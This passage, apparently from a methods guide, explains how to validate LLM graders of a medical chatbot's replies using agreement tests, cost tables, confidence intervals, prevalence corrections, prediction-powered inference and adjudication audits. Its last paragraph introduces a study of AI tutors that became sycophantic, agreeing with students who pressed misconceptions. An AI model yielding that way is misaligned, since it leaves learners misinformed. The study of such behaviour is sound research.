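Something similar happened in the experiments by Calderon and colleagues. People rating the consistency of summaries gave the top score 89 per cent of the time. The only model that passed on consistency was a small Mistral model that also gave mostly top scores, although its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of just 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test adjusted for lopsided labels, and a medical pilot should use it.

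The number of graders the team tried also matters. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested combinations of models and prompts for scoring student answers. At least one combination passed on 90 of the 103 criteria, but of the 5,787 combinations tested, only 42 per cent passed. With about 56 attempts per criterion, some of the best combinations may have passed by chance. A team that picks the best of many graders should test it again on held-out items.

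*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the need for the same people to judge every item. It repeatedly replaces one human verdict per item with the grader's and checks whether agreement within the group falls. Models passed about half of its tests on real data, and the results depended mainly on the task. Like the original test, it uses what people agree on as its reference, so it can't reveal errors that the grader and the people share.

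In a variant for teams with only one expert, such as a doctor, the team recruits less expert people, such as medical students, and tests whether the grader or the students come closer to the doctor's verdicts. This could show that the grader is a better substitute for that doctor than a student is, but not whether other doctors would agree with either.

### The test applied to German law exams

Nagl and colleagues used both versions of the test in BenGER, their benchmark for German legal reasoning. Examiners in this field disagree a lot. In an earlier experiment they cite, 23 examiners marked the same 15 exams, and the highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on the 18-point scale.

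For each of 15 exam tasks, Nagl and colleagues selected one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI and one by a model. Each of the 45 solutions received three blind reviews from a pool of five reviewers. The task's author also marked each solution, but not blind.

The main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average mark, above the essay-scoring floor of 0.70, but its pass/fail kappa of 0.60 is only "moderate". Its marks differed from the reviewers' average by 2.7 points on average, while the reviewers' own highest and lowest marks for a solution were typically 5.2 points apart.

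With an allowance of 0.15, GPT-5.4-mini beat three of the five blind reviewers on human-written solutions. Its winning rate of 0.60 was enough to pass the test. Claude Opus 4.7 did equally well, and four other graders failed.

Nagl and colleagues then took the task author's mark as the reference and asked whether the grader or each reviewer came closer to it. GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate was again 0.60 on human-written solutions, but 0.00 on model-written ones. The grader failed on the model-written solutions even though this version's allowance of 0.20, which they wrongly describe as stricter, made the test easier.

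They warn against relying on the passes because each reviewer had marked only 7 to 21 solutions, far fewer than the recommended 50 to 100. With five reviewers, a single win or loss also changes the winning rate by 0.20, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the main grader's winning rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95. They call the result promising but not established. Adding reviewers doesn't help if each judges very little. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated ten pairs each, and the winning rate was uninformative.

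The small sample may explain part of the 0.00 too. The 15 model-written solutions had 45 blind reviews, or nine per reviewer, so the grader had little chance of a statistically significant win. But its correlation with the reviewers was also lower on these solutions, at 0.64, and the winning rates of all six graders fell. Luna was also weaker on machine-written text in Kumar's study. A medical chatbot's grader will grade only model-written replies, so a pass on human writing is poor evidence that it can work alone.

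### Letting costs set the standard

A team can also work out its own standard from the consequences of the grader's mistakes. In the full run, 40 of the 1,000 replies are failures. The pilot's grader catches 28 of these, misses 12, and wrongly fails 72 good replies. If a doctor checks every reply that the grader fails, each false alarm adds one unnecessary check, and the team can also express the harm of a missed failure as a number of checks.

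The table compares this grader with a stricter one that has 90 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity. The stricter grader misses only 4 failures but fails 228 replies in total. For simplicity, we assume the doctor never makes a mistake.

| Total cost for 1,000 replies, in checks | A miss costs 2 checks | A miss costs 20 checks | A miss costs 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every reply unchecked | 80 | 800 | 8,000 |
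| Pilot's grader | 124 | 340 | 2,500 |
| Stricter grader | 236 | 308 | 1,028 |
| Doctor reads every reply | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a miss is only as bad as having to do 2 checks, grading isn't worthwhile. If it is as bad as 20, the stricter grader is the best option, even though its raw agreement in the pilot would be 82 per cent instead of 88 and its kappa 0.55 instead of 0.63. A team that insisted on a "substantial" kappa would therefore reject the stricter grader.

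At 200 checks, neither grader is good enough, and the doctor should read everything. The same arithmetic gives the sensitivity that a grader would need. If *s* is its sensitivity and its specificity stays at 92.5 per cent, it costs the same as a doctor reading every reply when

40*s* + 72 + 200 × 40 × (1 − *s*) = 1,000

The first two terms are the replies the doctor has to check, and the third is the penalty for the failures the grader misses. The solution is *s* = 0.89, so the grader must catch at least 89 per cent of failures.

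The clinicians have to decide how much weight to give a missed failure, and they should do so before they see the pilot's results, or they may be tempted to choose a figure that lets the grader pass. The weight will differ between criteria, since a wrong dose can do far more harm than a badly formatted citation. It also depends on how the team will use the verdicts. If the team only uses them to compare two versions of the chatbot, a missed failure matters less than whether the grader misses the same share of failures in both.

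## What does a small pilot say about the full run?

When a missed failure costs as much as 200 checks, a grader has to catch at least 89 per cent of failures. The pilot's grader caught 28 out of 40, or 70 per cent, but it might have caught a few more or fewer of another 40. A 95 per cent *confidence interval* is a range calculated so that, if the team repeated the pilot many times, about 95 per cent of the ranges would contain the true figure. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from 55 to 82 per cent for the grader's sensitivity and from 87 to 96 per cent for its specificity, which was 148 out of 160 in the pilot.

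The pilot is therefore large enough to reject this grader, since even the upper end of its interval, 0.82, is below 0.89, but it is too small to approve a good one. If another grader caught 36 of the 40 failures (0.90), its interval would run from 0.77 to 0.96, so its true sensitivity could still be well below 0.89.

### How many replies to review

The interval for sensitivity is more than three times as wide as the one for specificity, mainly because the pilot has only 40 failures and 160 good replies. The margin of error on a share *s*, measured on *n* replies, is roughly

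1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

The team needs 81 failures to estimate a sensitivity of about 70 per cent to within 10 points, and 323 to estimate it to within 5. If 4 per cent of replies are failures, it would have to review about 2,000 random replies to find 81 failures and about 8,000 to find 323. A random pilot of 200 would contain only about eight. If the grader caught six of them, the interval for its sensitivity would run from 0.41 to 0.93.

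The number of failures therefore matters more than the size of the pilot, both overall and for each criterion. If one reply in 100 recommends a dangerous dose, a random pilot of 200 replies will contain only about two examples.

### Random, stratified and disagreement-seeking samples

A random sample is the easiest to interpret. Each reply has the same chance of selection, so the team can calculate every rate without weights. But if failures are rare, the reviewer wastes much of their time on good replies.

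In a *stratified sample*, the team divides the replies into groups and decides how many to review from each. It can group them by the grader's verdicts, since nobody knows yet which replies are really failures. Suppose the grader has graded all 10,000 replies in the full run and failed 1,000 of them. The reviewer judges 50 of those 1,000 and 150 of the 9,000 it passed, mixed together so the reviewer can't tell which is which.

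| | Grader failed | Grader passed |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in the full run | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Replies reviewed | 50 | 150 |
| Replies that each reviewed one represents | 20 | 60 |
| Failures the reviewer finds | 14 | 2 |
| Estimated failures in the full run | 280 | 120 |

The weights in the third row are essential. With them, sensitivity is 280/400, or 70 per cent. Without them, it would be 14/16, or 88 per cent, because the sample contains a much larger share of the replies the grader failed than of those it passed. Specificity would be too low, at 80 per cent instead of 92.5. This is a milder form of verification bias, and weighting corrects it because the reviewer has looked at replies from both groups.

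However, because of the weights, the sensitivity estimate depends heavily on the two misses in the sample. It would have been 82 per cent if the reviewer had found one miss, and 61 per cent if the reviewer had found three.

A *disagreement-seeking sample* concentrates on replies that are likely to expose a problem, such as those on which two graders disagree. It can provide many useful cases for revising a rubric, but it estimates rates poorly. Suppose two graders disagree on 800 of the 10,000 replies, and the reviewer judges 160 of those and 40 of the other 9,200. Each judged reply then has a weight of 5 in the first group and 230 in the second. A single failure among the 40 would count as 230 failures, more than half of the 400 in the full run.

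### Correcting the failure rate

The grader fails 10 per cent of the 10,000 replies in the full run, but some of those are false alarms, and the grader also misses some real failures. If the team knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true failure rate from that 10 per cent. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests.

The grader's fails are the real failures it catches plus the good replies it wrongly fails:

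observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the pilot's figures, the corrected failure rate is (0.10 + 0.925 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.925 − 1) = 0.025/0.625 = 4 per cent. The denominator is Youden's J, which measures how much more often the grader fails bad replies than good ones. If J were zero, the grader would fail both equally often and its verdicts would contain no information about the failure rate.

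The corrected rate is uncertain because the observed rate, sensitivity and specificity all come from samples. The *delta method* estimates how much a small error in each would move the result, then combines the effects:

variance = [*o*(1 − *o*)/10,000 + *t*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/40 + (1 − *t*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/160] / J²

Here *o* is the observed rate, *t* the corrected rate, *Se* sensitivity and *Sp* specificity. The three terms inside the square brackets are about 0.000009, 0.000008 and 0.000400. The margin of error is 6.4 points, which puts the upper end of the interval at about 10 per cent. The lower end is 0 because a failure rate can't be negative.

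About 96 per cent of the variance comes from the third term, the uncertainty about specificity. Nearly all the replies are good, so a small change in the false alarm rate affects many of them. If specificity were 90 per cent instead of 92.5, false alarms alone would account for all the grader's fails and the corrected rate would be zero. If it were 95 per cent, the corrected rate would be 7.7 per cent. If the grader judged a million replies instead of 10,000, the margin would fall only from 6.4 to 6.3 points. To narrow it substantially, the reviewer would have to judge more good replies. With 640 of them instead of 160, the margin would be 3.4 points.

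The best mix of replies therefore depends on the pilot's purpose. A pilot needs more failures to estimate sensitivity, but more good replies to correct a low failure rate. For a correction, Lee and colleagues give an approximate rule for dividing a fixed number of human verdicts between failures and good replies. With 200 verdicts in this example, the rule gives about 36 failures and 164 good replies, which is almost the mix the pilot already has.

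### When the correction is worth making

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with a grader much like this one. The simulated grader caught 70 per cent of bad answers and passed 90 per cent of good ones. Each simulation had 1,000 answers to grade and 200 with human labels, and they ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. Intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95 per cent of the time at every level.

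They also estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots in Chatbot Arena, where users compare two answers to the same prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99 per cent of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

A team with 200 human verdicts could also ignore the grader and calculate the failure rate from those verdicts alone. If the reviewer in the example judged 200 randomly chosen replies and failed eight, the estimate would be 4 per cent with a margin of 2.7 points, less than half the margin of the corrected rate.

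Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a more precise estimate than human verdicts alone. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85 per cent when half of the replies are failures, the most favourable case. By the same formula, both must be about 97 per cent when only 4 per cent are failures. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier comparison task, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

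Because the correction uses sensitivity and specificity, it works with an enriched pilot, provided that the pilot's failures are as hard to spot as those in the full run. If the team enriched the pilot with replies that users had complained about, its failures may be unusually obvious. The grader's accuracy can also vary between types of reply, such as short and long ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a related method, with a stratified version for graders whose accuracy is uneven.

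### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* estimates the grader's average error directly, without calculating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any study that combines many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements, and they trace its basic formula to survey sampling. For a failure rate, the estimate is

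grader's fail rate in the full run − (grader's fail rate in the pilot − reviewer's fail rate in the pilot)

The part in brackets is called the *rectifier*. Suppose that, in a random pilot of 200 replies, the reviewer fails 8 and the grader fails 21, including 6 of the reviewer's 8. The rectifier is 10.5 − 4 = 6.5 percentage points, and the estimated failure rate is 10 − 6.5 = 3.5 per cent.

The formula is valid only with a random pilot or appropriate weights. In the enriched pilot, the grader and the reviewer each failed 40 replies, so the rectifier would be zero and the estimate would stay at 10 per cent, which is 6 points too high.

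Even with a random pilot, the result has a margin of 4.0 points, worse than the 2.7 from the reviewer's verdicts alone. The grader makes so many false alarms that estimating its average error is harder than estimating the failure rate. *PPI++* (2023) reduces this problem by deciding how much to rely on the grader:

reviewer's fail rate in the pilot + λ × (grader's fail rate in the full run − grader's fail rate in the pilot)

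Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 removes the grader's influence. The method uses the λ that gives the smallest variance. In the example, λ is about 0.27 and the margin falls to 2.5 points.

Here are the results for different ways of using 200 human verdicts in the example. The margins are approximate because the samples contain so few failures.

| Sample and method | Estimated failure rate | Margin of error |
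|---|---|---|
| Enriched pilot, Rogan–Gladen | 4.0% | 6.4 points |
| Random pilot, Rogan–Gladen | 3.3% | 5.7 points |
| Random pilot, prediction-powered inference | 3.5% | 4.0 points |
| Random pilot, reviewer's verdicts alone | 4.0% | 2.7 points |
| Random pilot, PPI++ | 3.9% | 2.5 points |
| Sample stratified by the grader's verdict, weighted | 4.0% | 2.1 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, so the order of the methods here doesn't depend on these particular numbers. A team that can draw a random or properly weighted pilot therefore has little reason to use Rogan–Gladen on a single chatbot.

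Both methods also require a pilot that was not used to tune the grader. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes this point about predictions in general. Suppose the team amends the rubric to remove 8 of the 12 false alarms in the pilot, but the new wording fits only those replies. The grader's specificity would be 97.5 per cent on the pilot but still 92.5 per cent on new replies. With the pilot figure, the Rogan–Gladen formula would correct the observed 10 per cent to 11 per cent instead of 4.

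### How many human verdicts can a grader save?

The move from 2.7 to 2.5 points is a small reward for having a model grade 10,000 replies. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no cleverer formula could do much better with the same data. They consider any unbiased estimate based on pass-or-fail verdicts, with a random sample for the human ones. However many replies the grader judges, it can multiply the value of the human verdicts by at most

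1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the reviewer's. In the full run, ρ is 0.41, the phi coefficient from the comparison of agreement statistics. The limit is therefore 1/(1 − 0.17), or 1.2, so 200 human verdicts plus the grader are worth at most 240 human verdicts.

Their main result concerns graders that are no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its own task. If the grader's raw agreement with the reviewer is at least 50 per cent but no higher than the model's pass rate, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the limit is at most 2. The example meets this condition, because the grader agrees with the reviewer on 91.6 per cent of the chatbot's replies, and 96 per cent of the replies are good.

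High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader's verdicts can be uncorrelated with the reviewer's at any agreement rate from 50 to just under 100 per cent. When they are uncorrelated, the limit is 1. The verdicts of the grader that passes almost everything are close to uncorrelated with the reviewer's.

In their experiments on multiple-choice exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the limit stayed below 2 for pass-or-fail verdicts, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem applies to any grader. A grader that makes only a fraction *e* of the evaluated model's mistakes raises the limit to 2/*e*. For 200 human verdicts to be worth 2,000 in the medical example, the grader would have to be wrong on no more than 0.8 per cent of replies, a fifth of the chatbot's failure rate.

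This is most likely when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For instance, checking whether a cited article mentions a drug may be easy, even if writing a reliable answer about the drug is hard.

The limit assumes a random sample, so stratified sampling can also partly avoid it. In the table, 200 human verdicts stratified by the grader's verdict are as informative as about 345 random ones. Dorner and colleagues expect only modest gains from stratified sampling when the evaluated model is at the frontier.

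### One pilot for two chatbots

If a grader saves so few verdicts on one chatbot, a team may want to reuse the pilot for the next. Prediction-powered inference generally needs a new pilot for each chatbot, because it estimates the grader's average error on that chatbot's replies. Rogan–Gladen can reuse the old pilot if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both chatbots.

Suppose chatbot A has a true failure rate of 4 per cent and chatbot B has one of 3 per cent. But B writes longer replies with more citations, and the grader wrongly fails 10 per cent of its good ones, compared with 7.5 per cent of A's. Sensitivity is 70 per cent for both. The grader then fails 11.8 per cent of B's replies. If the team corrects this figure using the error rates from A's pilot, it gets (0.118 + 0.925 − 1)/0.625 = 6.9 per cent, so B appears much worse than A.

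The interval would give no warning. When both corrections use the same pilot, specificity cancels out of the difference:

difference in corrected rates = difference in observed rates / J

The interval around a single rate was wide mainly because specificity was uncertain. Without that uncertainty, the estimated difference between the chatbots is 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 4.4 if the grader judges 10,000 replies from each, so the team would confidently choose the wrong chatbot. Dividing by J has also enlarged the misleading 1.8-point gap between the observed rates, and a worse grader, with a lower J, would enlarge it more.

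Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The graders read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the right answer. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals.

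| | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's pilot for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate pilots | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate pilots | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Correcting with the shared pilot made the error worse. Both graders were much less accurate on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. For Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using a separate pilot for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals became too wide to be useful. With the same total number of human labels as the shared pilot, PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead about threefold.

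Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model, with an interval for the difference. The team shouldn't share a pilot between models if that interval excludes zero, and sharing may be unsafe even if it includes zero. On maths questions, both graders' intervals for the difference in J included zero, and Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points. But the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both deficits excluded zero.

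In the medical example, the team needs at least some human verdicts on each chatbot's replies. The same applies to two versions of one chatbot if the newer version writes differently.

### Remapping scores

The corrections so far adjust an average. A team can also use human labels to learn a rule that converts each grader score into the score a reviewer would probably give. The simplest rule adds a constant to every score, which is enough for the harsh grader in the earlier example. *Isotonic regression* is more flexible and can learn any rule in which a higher grader score never becomes a lower final score. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability.

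In *SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a method developed at Microsoft, the grader uses a fixed prompt to rate each item on several qualities, such as coherence and helpfulness. A small statistical model then learns from human labels, typically 100 to 500, how to combine those ratings. This model trains in under a minute on an ordinary processor, and the team doesn't have to change the grader or its prompt.

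On SummEval, a collection of summaries with expert ratings, remapping a single score reduced the typical error (the root mean squared error) from 1.46 to 0.52 but left the rank correlation with human ratings at 0.60. The remapping never reverses the order of two scores, so it can correct for a harsh grader but can't fix a pair of summaries that the grader ranked the wrong way round. Combining several scores can change the order, and it raised the rank correlation to 0.74 and reduced the error to 0.42.

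SAJA didn't help on every dataset. On a set of conversations between people and AI systems, accuracy was 65 per cent for the raw grader, 67 per cent after remapping one score and 61 per cent with SAJA, although SAJA had the highest F1. The number of labels needed also varied. A fifth of the labels gave nearly the full benefit on SummEval, but not on MT-Bench, where the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. There, a fifth of the labels gave an AUC of 0.46, no better than chance (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and using all of them raised it to 0.82.

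The team can't reliably measure the small model's remaining error with the same labels that trained it. They can set some labels aside for that purpose, or use the method from *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), which uses one small set for both training and measuring error. In the paper's tests, this method gave more precise results than setting labels aside.

### What correction leaves unchanged

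Remapping can improve individual verdicts only if the grader's output contains enough information to separate good replies from bad ones. The medical grader returns only "pass" or "fail". In the full run, 28 per cent of the replies it fails are bad, compared with 1.3 per cent of those it passes. Good replies are the majority in both groups, so the remapping with the fewest errors would pass everything. Ratings on several criteria, or a confidence score, would give a statistical model more information.

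Kola and colleagues use their system's confidence to decide which comparisons a person should judge. On MT-Bench, the system could reach 99.6 per cent accuracy on the 44 per cent of comparisons it was most confident about, leaving the rest to a person.

Correcting the total from 1,000 failures to 400 doesn't change the verdict on any individual reply. The formula can't identify the 720 or so false alarms among the grader's fails, or the 120 missed failures among the 9,000 replies it passed. Finding them requires reading the replies or grading them again with a better grader.

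## When grader and reviewer disagree, which of them is wrong?

The 24 replies on which the grader and the reviewer disagreed are the obvious place to look for individual mistakes. In the statistics so far, we have counted all 24 as the grader's errors. The reviewer may have been wrong on some, and on others neither may be wrong, because the rubric didn't settle the case.

### Six causes and how to test for them

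A *slip by the grader* is a mistake that anyone can confirm from the text, such as writing that a cited trial found a benefit when it found none. Looking up the passage that the grader's reason relies on is a more reliable check than running the grader again, because a model may misread the same table in the same way every time.

Reviewers make slips too, such as overlooking a footnote. To check for one, the team can give the reply back to the reviewer a few weeks later, mixed in with others and with both verdicts hidden. If the reviewer reverses the verdict and can point to what they missed, the original verdict was a slip. If they reverse it but can't point to anything they missed, their standard may have changed. Showing the reviewer the grader's reason would be quicker, but it could anchor them.

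Sometimes the rubric has two readings. The medical rubric requires a cited source to support each medical claim, but it doesn't specify whether one unsupported claim fails the whole reply. The team can write out both readings and run the grader with each. If the verdict changes with the reading, the wording caused the disagreement. If the grader still passes the reply when told that one unsupported claim means a fail, it has probably overlooked the claim.

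The rubric may also not cover the case. To check, the team asks the grader and the reviewer which words in the rubric decide it. When a rule has two readings, they point to the same words but interpret them differently. When the rubric doesn't cover the case, at least one of them has to give a reason from outside the rubric, such as "everyone knows that".

The grader and reviewer may disagree because only one of them had some relevant information. This is easy to miss because both verdicts can be sound. For example, the grader may have received only an article's abstract, while the reviewer opened the full text and found that the trial excluded pregnant women. The test is to give both the same material and see whether they still disagree.

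The remaining disagreements may be *defensible differences of judgement*. Suppose a reply states that a drug "often" causes nausea, and the source reports nausea in 12 per cent of patients. Two careful doctors could disagree about whether the source supports the claim. The team can ask several qualified people to judge the reply blind. If they split, and nobody can point to something the others overlooked, neither verdict is wrong, and the team should mark the reply as contested in the log.

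It makes sense to leave this test until last because it takes the most expert time, while comparing what the grader and the reviewer each received takes minutes.

### Sorting the 24 overrides

Suppose the team runs these tests and can explain all 24 overrides by the first four causes.

| Cause | Replies | Grader | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings: the reply has a source for only some of its claims | 8 | Pass | Fail |
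| Omitted case: the reply makes a common-knowledge claim and cites no source | 7 | Fail | Pass |
| Slip by the grader | 6 | 3 pass, 3 fail | 3 fail, 3 pass |
| Slip by the reviewer | 3 | 1 pass, 2 fail | 1 fail, 2 pass |

Only 6 of the 24 disagreements are clear mistakes by the grader. A better model might avoid those, but it would still have to guess what the rubric means in the 15 cases where the rubric is unclear. The grader seems to have passed replies whose sources supported their main claims and failed replies with no source. The reviewer wanted a source for every claim except obvious ones, such as that people with a fever should drink enough water.

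Sorting the disagreements also shows why the grader had as many misses as false alarms. One unsettled question accounts for 8 of the 12 misses, and another accounts for 7 of the 12 false alarms.

### Adjudication

*Adjudication* is a further judgement that settles a disagreement. Suppose a second doctor adjudicates the 24 disputed replies by applying the rubric literally. "Each medical claim" then includes obvious claims, so this doctor fails both the 8 partly sourced replies and the 7 common-knowledge ones. The doctor also corrects 3 slips by the reviewer and 6 by the grader, and so agrees with the grader on 10 replies (7 + 3) and with the reviewer on 14 (8 + 6).

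A different adjudicator could reach a different result from the same replies. If the clinician who sets the standard decided that common knowledge needs no source, the grader would be right on only 3 of the 24. The team therefore has to decide beforehand whether the adjudicator should enforce the rubric as written or as intended.

Adjudication gives the team better verdicts on the 24 replies, but putting those verdicts back into the agreement table causes a problem. Replacing the reviewer's verdict on the 10 replies where the second doctor agreed with the grader raises agreement from 176 to 186 of 200, or from 88 to 93 per cent.

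This procedure can't lower agreement, because each disputed reply either stays a disagreement or becomes an agreement, and nobody rechecks the other 176. Tossing a coin would raise agreement slightly more than the second doctor did, to about 94 per cent, since it would favour the grader on about 12 of the 24 disputed replies.

### The medical dispute over discrepant analysis

Medical researchers call this procedure *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*, and they argued for years about its use in evaluating tests for infections such as chlamydia. The older method, culture, grows the bacteria from a specimen in a laboratory and misses some infections. Newer tests that copy and detect the bacteria's DNA could find more of them. When a new test was positive and culture was negative, the new test might be right, but a comparison with culture would count its result as a false positive.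 Many researchers therefore ran a third test on the specimens where the first two disagreed.

Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that this method makes the new test look too good, even if the third test is perfect. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, partly defended it. They found that its bias in specificity was small, and generally smaller than the bias from relying on culture alone. Their defense was weaker for sensitivity, where the result depended on whether culture ever gave a false positive.

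Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected the defence and argued that a typical published example gave clinically important overestimates of both figures. He also objected on principle to letting a new test help determine who is really infected, which discrepant analysis does by using the new test's result to decide which specimens get a third test. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that the bias is usually upward and that its size depends on the share of abnormal specimens. When that share is low, the bias is particularly marked for sensitivity and for the proportion of positive results that are correct.

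The changes can be large. *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* reports figures for a new test before and after a second method resolved the disagreements. Sensitivity rose only from 93.6 to 94.5 per cent, but specificity rose from 88.6 to 93.6 per cent, and the proportion of positive results that were correct rose from 71.0 to 84.3 per cent. These figures alone don't show how much of each increase was a fair correction and how much was bias.

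The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against using the revised figures. An invented example in the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) shows why. A new test and an imperfect comparison test agree on 211 of 220 patients. A perfect third test, given only to the other 9, shows that the new test was right on 8 of them. Giving the third test to every patient reveals that both original tests were also wrong on 7 of the 211 patients they agreed on.

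| | Compared with the imperfect test | After resolving the 9 disagreements | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that match | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |

The procedure made the new test look nearly perfect, although it misses about one infection in seven. Six of the seven shared errors were infections that both tests missed.

The FDA recommends reporting the original table and keeping any results from the third test separate. To estimate sensitivity and specificity without bias, researchers must also re-test at least some of the patients on whom the tests agreed, using the best available method of establishing the truth. Repeating either original test on the disputed patients provides no useful information about accuracy, and neither does asking the grader again when it disagrees with the reviewer.

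The revised figures are sometimes closer to the truth than the original ones, though. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) gives an invented example in which a new test's sensitivity is 90 per cent when measured against an imperfect comparison test and 95.6 per cent when measured against the truth. Resolving only the disagreements would give 98.6 per cent, which is too high but closer than 90. A researcher who checks none of the agreed cases can't know which figure to trust.

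### Auditing the replies on which both agreed

The remedy is to re-judge a random sample of the agreed replies as well. In the pilot, the grader and the reviewer both failed 28 replies and both passed 148. Suppose the team draws a quarter of each group, 7 agreed fails and 37 agreed passes, and mixes these 44 replies with the 24 disputed ones. The second doctor then judges all 68 without seeing any earlier verdicts or knowing which replies are disputed.

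The second doctor overturns 2 of the 44 audited replies, both passed by the grader and the reviewer, who may have overlooked a claim in a long final paragraph. Each audited reply represents four agreed replies, so the 176 agreed replies probably contain about 8 shared errors. On that estimate, the grader was right on 168 of the agreed replies and 10 of the disputed ones, or 178 of 200. This lowers its estimated accuracy from 93 to 89 per cent.

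| | Reviewer's original verdicts as the reference | Second doctor's verdicts on the disputes only | With the audit of agreed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement or accuracy | 88% | 93% | 89% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 77% | 66% |
| Specificity | 92.5% | 98.0% | 97.9% |

Here the defence by Green and colleagues holds for specificity. Using the second doctor's verdicts on the disputes alone gives almost the same figure as the full audit, while the original comparison is more than 5 points too low. But resolving only the disputes makes the sensitivity estimate worse, because eight extra failures change a total of 48 failures much more than a total of 152 good replies. Failures are rarer in the full run, so sensitivity could be distorted more there, even if only a small share of the agreed passes are failures that both grader and reviewer missed.

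The estimate of 8 shared errors is rough. With two of 44 verdicts overturned, there could be anywhere from 2 to about 25 shared errors among the 176, which would put the grader's accuracy between about 80 and 92 per cent. Even if the second doctor had overturned none, there could be about ten. A team that needs a precise figure has to audit more agreed replies, and Hawkins and colleagues give formulas for calculating how many. In their example, 800 specimens, 200 from each cell of the table, gave the same precision for sensitivity as about 1,450 drawn at random.

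The audit also depends on the second doctor being right. *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* carried a similar risk when it settled 52 disagreements between DNA tests by running a third test on the same DNA preparations. The third test matched the new test in 34 cases, but if a preparation had contained too little bacterial DNA, all three tests could have missed the infection. Similarly, a second doctor who trained with the first may miss the same things, and a doctor who receives only the abstracts can't notice what appears only in the full articles.

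We don't need an audit to compare how often the grader and the reviewer were right, because errors they share count equally against both. The second doctor agreed with the reviewer on 14 disputed replies and with the grader on 10, so the reviewer was right slightly more often, although a gap that small could easily be chance.

The ratio of the grader's sensitivity to the reviewer's also doesn't depend on how many failures both missed. By the second doctor's verdicts, the grader caught 37 failures and the reviewer caught 39, so the grader's sensitivity is 95 per cent of the reviewer's. This is why Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues (2001), in *Relative Accuracy of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests and Culture in Detecting Chlamydia*, used relative measures when researchers had re-tested only some of the disagreements. But the ratio doesn't show whether the grader and reviewer are both good or both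 poor.

### An audit of two graders in a tutoring study

A study of AI tutors shows how many errors can remain among agreed verdicts. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested whether two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would keep correcting a student who pushed back. The student stated a misconception, then pressed the tutor to agree by using misplaced jargon, citing class notes or asking not to be told they were wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci call a tutor that gave in *sycophantic*.

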